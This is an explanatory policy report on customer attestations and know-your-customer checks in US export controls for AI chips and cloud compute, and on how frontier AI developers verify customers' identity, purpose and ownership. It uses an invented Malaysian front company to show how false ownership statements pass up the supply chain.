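# Customer attestations for cloud compute and frontier AI models, and whether penalties for false statements deter

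## What a customer attestation is and what it is for

A customer attestation, also called a self-certification, is a statement of fact or intent that a customer signs or clicks to confirm, and that the supplier relies on. Suppliers that sell AI chips, rent out computing power or provide access to the strongest AI models collect these statements before they serve a customer, and sometimes again afterwards. The customer states who it is, who owns it, where it is and what it will do with the product.

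A supplier can check some of a customer's statements against a passport or a company register. Statements about hidden owners or future use are much harder to check, so the supplier and the government rely partly on the customer's fear of being punished for lying. US policy on AI chips now relies on such statements. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026 under which the need for an export licence can depend on where a foreign data centre's customers have their headquarters. A chip seller has few ways to learn that except by asking.

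### The terms

Cloud compute is computing power rented over a network. US rules call the service infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021), defines it as a service that provides processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition includes free trials and covers both shared machines and machines rented to a single customer. The customer uses the chips without ever possessing them, which lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains the term as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there.

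A customer who buys access to a frontier model gets the use of an existing model, whereas a cloud customer with enough chips can train a new one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adopts a definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose AI models that could have dangerous capabilities. The developer keeps the model on machines it controls, and the customer sends it requests through a website or a programming interface.

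An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 (BIS, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The restrictions single out Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which include China. Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends on facts that the buyer knows better than the seller. An end-use statement is an attestation about what the customer will do with the goods or computing power, and an end-user statement names who will use them.

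Know your customer (KYC) is the set of procedures a supplier uses to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. Customer attestations supply much of the information for these procedures. Identity verification is the part of KYC in which the supplier checks a claimed identity against evidence, such as a passport, a live photograph or an entry in a company register. A passport can confirm that a director is who she claims to be, but it does not show whose money she is spending.

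To do that, the supplier has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on its papers. US banks look for individuals who hold 25% or more of the equity or who have significant responsibility for control, according to RegAlert's summary of the *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). The export rules for AI chips depend instead on the country where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but neither test works if the owner is well hidden.

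### From banks to cloud compute

The practice comes from banking. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *31 CFR B Chapter 1, Part 103*, required each bank to keep a written Customer Identification Program suited to its size and type of business. In May 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's bureau against money laundering, issued a customer due diligence rule that also requires banks to identify the people behind company customers. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) covers this rule. President Trump extended the idea to cloud computing on 19 January 2021 with Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Secretary to propose, within 180 days, regulations requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The order concerns foreign hackers who rent American servers, then move to other servers and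 destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through legal process. It says foreign resellers make evasion easier, and it does not mention AI. Proposals covering AI followed in 2023. Brad Smith of Microsoft called for techniques modelled on KYC (know your customer), and in October Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers identify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. President Biden's order on AI, issued the same month, extended the 2021 plan to foreign resellers. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a single rule to implement both orders, as the law firm Akin recounts in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

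### Why suppliers do the asking

Private companies do most frontier AI development, and authorities often depend on what those companies report about themselves. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore propose using compute providers as intermediaries. A provider already holds billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, and it can refuse service. The paper compares providers with banks and with airlines, which verify passengers' identities and can deny boarding. BIS's guidance to exporters on knowing their customers describes industry's role in preventing unlawful exports as a "front line of defense".

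American courts can reach an American cloud company even if they cannot reach a foreign customer that lies to it. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that most cloud providers were in the United States, which gave US regulators a way to reach AI developers elsewhere.

The argument is stronger for rented computing power than for chips. Egan and Heim observe that nobody can take back a chip or control its use once it has gone abroad, whereas a cloud provider sees how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. So a chip seller has one good chance to ask questions, before shipment, while a cloud provider can ask again after three months and compare the answers with the customer's bills.

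A weakness of this arrangement is that cloud providers are paid by the customers they screen. A provider that asks hard questions can lose business to one that does not, and Heim and colleagues expect AI work to move to countries with looser oversight unless several governments adopt similar rules. The 2021 order told Commerce to avoid placing an undue burden on providers and allowed exemptions for those with good security practices.

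### One customer signs up

Suppose that Larkfield Trading, an invented company registered in Malaysia, wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months in a Malaysian data centre run by an American cloud company. The order exceeds the threshold in the November 2026 rule, which equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

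Larkfield has imported office furniture since it opened eight months ago. Its only shareholder, who is also its director, holds the shares on behalf of a company in Shenzhen, in China, which wants the chips. A careful supplier would put roughly these questions to it:

| Question | Larkfield's answer | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Name and date of incorporation | Larkfield Trading, eight months ago | As stated |
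| Address | An office in Kuala Lumpur | As stated |
| Contact details and means of payment | The director's telephone and email; transfers from a local bank | As stated, though the money comes from Shenzhen |
| Beneficial owners | The director, a Malaysian resident | She is a front for the Shenzhen company |
| Location of headquarters and of any ultimate parent | Kuala Lumpur; no parent | Shenzhen |
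| End users | Larkfield's own staff | Engineers in Shenzhen |
| Purpose | A customer-service model for Malaysian retailers | A large language model for the Shenzhen company |

No single rule prescribes this exact list. Executive Order 13984 directed Commerce to require records that include the customer's name, address, contact details and payment, as well as a log of the internet addresses from which the customer connects. In May 2025, BIS advised chip exporters to verify details including the date of incorporation and the ownership structure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*.

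The supplier asks about a customer's parent company because the customer's own address, in Kuala Lumpur for example, is not enough to determine whether an export licence is required. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever those subsidiaries operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

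The questions about end users and purpose come from ordinary export practice. BIS publishes a list of red flags, circumstances that oblige a supplier to inquire further before proceeding. One is an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A furniture importer seeking a thousand AI chips raises much the same concern, so Larkfield needs its story about retailers to explain the order.

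Larkfield's answer about its purpose is also a forecast, unlike its address, which is a present fact. An honest customer can give a forecast in January that no longer holds in April, so to call the statement a lie, someone has to show what the customer intended on the day it signed.

Customers' answers also go beyond the cloud company. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS now expects chip exporters to obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including checks on direct and indirect ownership. BIS also lets an exporter repeat a customer's representations in the documents it files, unless red flags oblige it to verify them. A false statement about ownership can therefore pass from the cloud company to its server supplier and then to BIS without any of them contacting the actual owner.

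### Four jobs

An attestation can serve four separate purposes: deterring liars, informing the supplier, helping to prove later that a liar acted knowingly, and protecting the supplier from blame. Larkfield lied, so deterrence failed in its case, but the form its director signed may still serve any of the other three. Evidence that smugglers sign false statements therefore bears on deterrence but doesn't settle whether the statements were worth collecting.

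Deterrence has to work before the customer signs. Someone who would have kept quiet if nobody had asked must now sign a specific false statement in a real name, and some people will prefer to go without the chips. Executive Order 13984 lists deterring foreign hackers as one of its aims. The effect depends on how severe the punishment is and how likely it is. Both may look small to the people behind Larkfield, because those in Shenzhen sign nothing and the director may doubt that an American prosecutor will ever pursue her. Deterrence is also hard to observe, since a customer who reads the form and gives up leaves little or no record.

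Attestations provide information mainly when customers are honest. If a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group fills in the form truthfully, the supplier learns that the deal may need a licence, and the subsidiary may first learn of the restriction from the question. False answers can also be informative if other evidence contradicts them. One of BIS's red flags is a customer stating that it will not use certain equipment to make advanced chips when the equipment it has ordered has almost no other use. But a consistent lie gives the supplier no useful information, and it may do harm. Larkfield can tell from the question about headquarters which answer will get its account approved, and a form with no apparent problems can make the supplier less suspicious of an order than it would have been without the form.

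Proof matters because liability under export rules often depends on what a person knew. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. If nobody had asked Larkfield's director about ownership, she could later claim that she had no idea it mattered. Her signature under a sentence denying any Chinese parent makes that excuse much weaker and fixes the date and wording of her denial. It does not show that she knew the sentence was false. For that, investigators need messages, bank transfers or a witness, and the other records help here. The 2021 order lists assisting investigations as an aim alongside deterrence, and Heim and colleagues value record keeping because it links computing use to real people after an incident. A statement can be useful as proof only after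 somebody has lied, but easier proof should also make punishment more likely and so strengthen deterrence.

Under the BIS guidance, an exporter has no duty to verify or "go behind" what a customer tells it unless there are red flags or an express requirement to do so. A supplier that accepted a false statement in good faith and saw no red flags therefore has a defence. This gives suppliers a reason to collect attestations even if they don't expect them to deter liars, and a reason to prefer answers that raise no concerns over more revealing ones.

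BIS guidance forbids companies from deliberately avoiding knowledge of a customer's end use, which it calls self-blinding. An example is telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. The guidance warns that such a policy usually counts as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's. Larkfield's order is a red flag on its face, so the cloud company could not rely on the form without inquiring further. The November 2026 rule is stricter for companies further up the chain. According to the National Law Review, a data centre's refusal to provide information about its customers is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, telling suppliers that in that case the rule presumes they know of a prohibited use.

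## What suppliers of chips and cloud compute must ask

The US Commerce Department has tried three times since 2024 to make suppliers question their customers about AI computing power. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but it appears never to have finished the rule. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it possible for exporters to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China, provided that they vouch for the buyer's checks on its own customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers chips bound for data centres outside the United States and requires exporters to find out who rents the chips.

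### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

Egan and Heim proposed their 2023 scheme partly because the chip controls let companies rent advanced chips that they could not lawfully buy. They wanted officials and industry to agree on a threshold of computing power and keep adjusting it, so that it would cover developers of frontier models but not most cloud customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers secure models and infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules by cutting off offenders.

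Commerce's proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024, had no size threshold for identity checks, so it would have covered even a foreigner renting one small server for a website. Each American provider would have had to write a Customer Identification Program, as banks do, and collect at least the identity, contact, payment and connection details listed in the 2021 order. A corporate customer would also have had to name its beneficial owners, under the same 25% ownership threshold that banks use.

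The provider would then have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, using documents or other methods of its choice, until it could reasonably believe it knew who they were. The duty did not cover accounts held entirely by Americans, so a provider would first have had to establish whether a customer was foreign. Larkfield Trading, the invented furniture importer in Kuala Lumpur, would have named its director as its sole owner. Her passport and the Malaysian company register would both have supported that answer.

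Many foreign customers buy American cloud services through a foreign reseller and never deal with the American provider. Commerce proposed that American providers make sure each foreign reseller ran an identification programme, hand a copy of that programme to the department within ten days of a request, and drop a reseller that failed to comply within 30 days. Every year the provider would have certified to Commerce that its own programme and those of its resellers were in order. It would therefore have been certifying checks that resellers, not the provider itself, had made on their customers.

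The proposal would also have required providers to report to Commerce, within 15 days, any foreign customer's transaction they knew of that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including its estimated number of operations and its expected start and end dates. President Biden's order of October 2023 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for such models. A provider could estimate the operations from its own usage records, but it would have depended largely on the customer to learn what the model was for.

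Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the reseller duties. He left in place his own order of January 2021, which calls for the identity checks. American cloud companies therefore appear to have no general federal duty to identify their foreign customers, although sanctions and export rules forbid them to deal with some.

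### H200-class chips for China

BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X qualify. To get this more favourable review, the exporter must supply certifications, some with supporting data. Several protect American buyers. For instance, the computing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

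The exporter cannot ship the chips out of the country until an independent laboratory has certified that the exporter's description of them is accurate. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It picks a representative sample from a batch and measures processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. If BIS withdraws a laboratory's approval, exporters that use it lose access to the case-by-case review until they find another.

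No independent party has to examine the customer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. The ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, gives the exporter a description of its KYC procedures, which the exporter forwards to BIS. The exporter also submits a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It would most likely get this list from the consignee too.

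Listing a customer does not block the sale. An honest list helps officials, who can compare the names with their own lists of military and sanctioned companies. But a consignee can leave off a customer that would cause trouble, and the exporter may have no way to notice.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS says the exporter certifies that the consignee "will employ rigorous" KYC procedures, but the regulation itself requires the exporter only to obtain and submit a description of them. If the consignee rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the consignee nor its renters will pass model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS lets the exporter do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means the exporter can rely on the consignee's own account.

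The hardware claim is tested, while the customer claim is certified, for a practical reason. A laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's performance before shipment, but the list of remote users concerns people abroad and may be out of date within a month. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications and promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of them by any method it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year under the policy and kept its standing estimate that each takes 29.7 minutes to submit. That is little time to describe another company's customer checks, though the estimate presumably excludes much of the work of collecting the evidence.

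### The November 2026 rule and its threshold

The January rule concerns chips that go to China openly. Chinese companies had also been able to use restricted chips by renting capacity in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

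BIS closed much of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) The rule's main provision is a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are bound for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides each application case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

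TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The threshold therefore works out as follows:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

Exceeding the threshold takes access to at least 758 H100s. The National Law Review article gives the same figure, or 95 servers of eight chips each, and calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would be enough. Larkfield's 1,000 H100s come to 15,832,000 TPP, about a third more than the threshold.

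This threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The 10^26 operations in Biden's 2023 order are even further above the threshold. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second each, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The November rule therefore covers companies far smaller than the frontier developers Egan and Heim had in mind.

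The threshold applies to what a data centre provides to covered companies, and WilmerHale reads it as counting their combined access. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit of 12 million TPP, at 12,665,600, though each is well below it. Only the operator can add up the total, and it must know which customers are Chinese-owned to get it right. A single false answer about a parent company could hide that the data centre is over the limit.

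BIS also adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so an operator can't stay under the limit by putting 500 of a customer's chips in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta if the two sites work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would add them together, and whether to serve customers from the restricted countries on separate infrastructure.

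A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, and the National Law Review article concludes that the rule by its terms does not cover computing power rented from an American facility. If Larkfield rented its 1,000 H100s in Oregon, § 744.24 would not require anyone to ask who owned Larkfield. The unfinished 2024 rule would have covered this case, at least for identity and ownership.

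### What the exporter must collect

An exporter needs a § 744.24 licence only if it has "knowledge", and it relies mainly on the data centre's records of customer checks to show that it had none. According to the National Law Review article, BIS required those checks to cover ownership to keep companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

A data centre's inability to answer counts as a red flag just as a refusal does, and an exporter that ships without resolving it faces the same presumption of knowledge. A seller can therefore no longer take comfort from a customer's refusal to discuss its business. But the rule can also put candid data centres at a disadvantage. If one data centre admits that it cannot trace the owners of a customer in the British Virgin Islands, it puts the sale at risk, while another that repeats the customer's assurance that its owners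 are Singaporean may get its chips, unless the exporter sees some other reason for doubt.

An exporter that ships without a licence because none is needed must also inform the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require one, as a separate article in the National Law Review (2026) explains. It must tell the recipient to follow BIS's KYC guidance too. This notice makes it harder for a data centre to claim afterwards that it did not know the rule, but it gives BIS no new information about who the tenants are.

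One exemption depends entirely on what the customer does with the computing power. No § 744.24 licence is necessary if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", the software that online shops and social networks use to rank and suggest products or posts. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that work, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The company relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. Because the same chips can also train a language model, the exemption gives a dishonest customer a good reason to describe its work as recommendation.

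The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion to prohibited users is too high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain pre-approved companies. In the first five countries, a recipient with an American headquarters or ultimate parent is exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date.

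The American cloud company that runs the data centre in Larkfield's case could receive chips in Malaysia under this exemption, but it would still come under § 744.24, which has no exception for data centres run by American companies. BIS will therefore receive regular data on shipments to American-owned sites in Malaysia, but those reports won't show who is behind Larkfield unless somebody in the chain has found out.

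### The chain of statements

Suppose a server maker wants to sell more H100 servers to the data centre that serves Larkfield, and that Larkfield itself provides a model to clients of its own. The information passes upwards through four parties before it reaches BIS:

**Client → Larkfield → data centre → server maker → BIS**

| Who makes the statement | Who receives it | What it concerns | What it rests on |
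|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's client | Larkfield | Who the client is and where its parent has its headquarters | The client's word |
| Larkfield | The data centre | Larkfield's owners, end users and purpose | Larkfield's word, and its client's |
| The data centre | The server maker | The results of its customer checks, and how much computing power goes to covered companies | Larkfield's answers, company registers and its own usage records |
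| The server maker | BIS | A licence application, or records if BIS asks for them | The data centre's records |

The data centre's usage records are the only item in the table that a party can establish for itself, in detail and at the time. The data centre knows that Larkfield has 1,000 chips and how heavily they are being used. Whether those chips count towards the 12 million depends on where Larkfield's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The data centre's evidence for that is the director's signed statement and a register entry that agrees with it. The server maker has copies of both. If the server maker concludes that it doesn't need a licence, it won't apply for one, so BIS may never look at the file.

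A data centre has to ask whom its customer is working for, because the rule covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, including access through an intermediary. Jones Day read the rule as also requiring a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for D:5 entities. A French software firm might, for example, rent 800 H100s in Singapore to train a model for a client in Shenzhen. The firm could truthfully say that it and its owners are French and that its own engineers will use the chips, and the arrangement may still need a licence. A data centre that asked only where the firm is headquartered would miss this. Even if the data centre asks about the client, the firm may know only what the client has chosen to tell it.

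Export law defines knowledge broadly, so an exporter that accepts an implausible story about furniture can be liable. But a consistent lie at the bottom of the supply chain can leave everyone above it without the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The server maker, the data centre and BIS could each follow the procedure, and someone in Shenzhen would still be using the chips. Prosecutors may then be able to charge only the people who lied.

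Extra checks by each party help only if they add evidence. The server maker's compliance staff add little by signing off on the same form that the data centre's staff have already read. Searching the Chinese company register, or asking who pays Larkfield's bills, could turn up information that the director did not supply.

### Tenants who change, and tenants already there

Chips stay in a data centre for years, during which its tenants can change. An exporter might ship in good faith to a site with no Chinese customers, and the operator might sign one six months later. BIS says that a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use counts as an in-country transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. It is sensible to give this continuing duty to the operator, which deals with the tenants, but the operator also earns rent from them.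 The exporter has already been paid by then and may not hear about the new tenant.

BIS says data centres that provided a significant amount of computing power to covered companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant", although the word seems to mean the 12 million TPP.

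An operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS that it serves Chinese-owned companies, which may amount to admitting a past violation. BIS maintains that an older control, § 744.23, already required a licence where a covered company was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of its computing power. It says that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. According to the National Law Review article, BIS's position is that this has been the law since 2023. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

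The two tests cover different data centres. A site with 400 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese company provides that company with only 4.7 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but it meets BIS's older test because the tenant uses 75% of the site. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to Chinese companies exceeds the new threshold, although those companies use only 10% of its capacity. The operator of the small site has a reason not to disclose its tenants fully, since the disclosure could be evidence against it. BIS is asking for disclosure from the companies with the most to lose from it, and the reward for coming forward is uncertain.

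### Whether BIS has the authority

Much of this depends on whether BIS has legal authority over cloud compute, which no court appears to have settled. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip transfers none of these to the customer. For that reason, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and WilmerHale notes that cloud companies have widely cited this guidance.

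BIS had also supported a bill to change the statute, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Levi Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* for the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

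Critics can fairly ask why BIS sought a power it now says it already had. The request suggests BIS may have lacked that power, but it doesn't settle the matter, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they already claim. BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls", since exporters already needed a licence to send these chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country. WilmerHale reads the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as a sign of disagreement inside the government as well. The release describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

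BIS's legal argument is strongest when a chip is sold for export. Setting conditions on the export based on the chip's expected use is ordinary export control, and it makes little difference whether a laboratory or remote tenants will use it. The argument is weaker for a chip that has been in Malaysia for two years and merely gets a new tenant, because BIS has to call the new tenancy a transfer of the chip, although the chip doesn't move and its owner stays the same. A challenger would also face an obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual provisions for judicial review. The challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers.

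If a court accepted that argument only for chips already abroad, exporters would still have to collect the data centre's customer checks before shipping. The operator could take on Chinese tenants afterwards, unless its contract or a licence condition forbade it, and the exporter's file might describe customers who had since left.

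## What developers of frontier models ask

The rules on chips and data centres cover computing power, but a customer who only wants to use a finished model answers questions written by the model's developer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish their questions in help pages, contracts and application forms. Both check identity against documents but mostly take a customer's word about purpose, asking for evidence of it only before they unlock a model's more dangerous abilities. They appear to check ownership least, although the export rules for chips depend on it.

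### Identity

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, which gave organisations access to its advanced models if they supplied a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now asks for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product, and its *API Organization Verification* lists what each involves. A business gives its legal name, its address, a description of its activities or intended use and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may check these details against company or tax registers. An individual photographs a physical ID and may also have to take a selfie to match it. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to open accounts on behalf of many companies.

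Anthropic hires an outside company, Persona Identities, to run similar checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a customer may have to show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for verification when a customer wants certain capabilities, and sometimes as part of routine checks. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, Anthropic says it will ask only a small subset of accounts flagged as suspicious or possibly fraudulent.

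Larkfield Trading, the hypothetical furniture importer with a hidden owner in Shenzhen, would probably pass both companies' document checks, because its papers are genuine and it lies about its owner and its plans.

A document check is also weak evidence of who uses the account a month later. OpenAI addresses this for individuals in its cybersecurity programme by requiring a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy off it. When the customer registers the key, OpenAI verifies signed information from the device about which model of key it is. This check is much stronger than any available for a customer's description of their plans, but the customer can still lend the key to someone else.

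### Purpose

Developers question customers most closely about their purpose in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank's testers and thieves. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to the public therefore refuse many security requests, and the companies relax these refusals for customers they have vetted.

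OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an individual needs a paid plan and must pass ID and KYC checks. Organisations apply separately, using a form on which they state who they are and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI then checks the applicant's ID and basic company information.

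The person who signs the form certifies that its contents are accurate to the best of their knowledge, after careful inquiry. The company, however, warrants in the contract that the information is true "in all respects" and promises to report any material change. If a manager copies a colleague's false answer onto the form in good faith, the manager's certification may be honest while the company is still in breach of contract.

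OpenAI allows only defensive and authorised security work under the programme, and treats a false or misleading answer as a material breach. It can then suspend access without a refund and pursue any legal remedy. If someone breaches the terms using the customer's login credentials and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large bank would take that liability seriously, but Larkfield has hardly any assets, so its promise to pay unlimited damages would be worth very little. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

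Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers and requires more evidence for the higher ones. The Defense Access tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Applicants verify their identity or business, describe their security work, attest to some security controls and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access also covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, and they must show a track record. A testing firm might supply an industry accreditation, or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm that has nothing of the kind needs all of the following:

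- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Larkfield would fail the first item because it opened eight months ago. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

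Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. An applicant has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

All this evidence concerns past work. Anthropic also asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target will approve each test in advance. A good record makes that promise more believable, but one employee of a respected firm could still use the model against a former employer.

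Unlike a chip seller, Anthropic can also examine what customers ask its model to do. To look for misuse, it requires participants to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Monitoring should catch someone who asks for help with extortion. It is less useful for telling whether a test is authorised, because a request to probe a server can look the same with or without the owner's permission.

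Anthropic also asks customers to attest to their own security, and it can enforce part of what they attest to. Its developer console keeps the cyber features off until the customer's access key settings meet the requirements. For Red Team Access, the customer must also attest to background checks on staff, which software settings can't confirm.

There is little public evidence on how strictly Anthropic reviews applications. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by the model under an earlier version of the programme and approved by Anthropic three hours later. The newsletter infers that published research and a known employer counted heavily. This inference fits the evidence Anthropic now requests, but it rests on one case. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme with banks'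 know-your-customer (KYC) checks and finds it unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability. Anthropic may well want both, as do exporters who collect end-use statements.

Anthropic similarly blocks professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models because the answers could also help someone cause harm. It has been working with the US government on a programme that gives life scientists access to its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls this the Life Sciences Verification Program and describes it as invitation-only. Inviting scientists lets Anthropic choose whom to vet before anyone fills in a form, but it may leave out capable scientists whom nobody at the company knows.

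### Ownership

Anthropic does not offer its services in China and some other "unsupported regions". Until September 2025 a Chinese company could get around this through a subsidiary elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that some did. Since then Anthropic has barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. An observer quoted by TRT World called this the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

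Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist pressure from its parent. The second is that such companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

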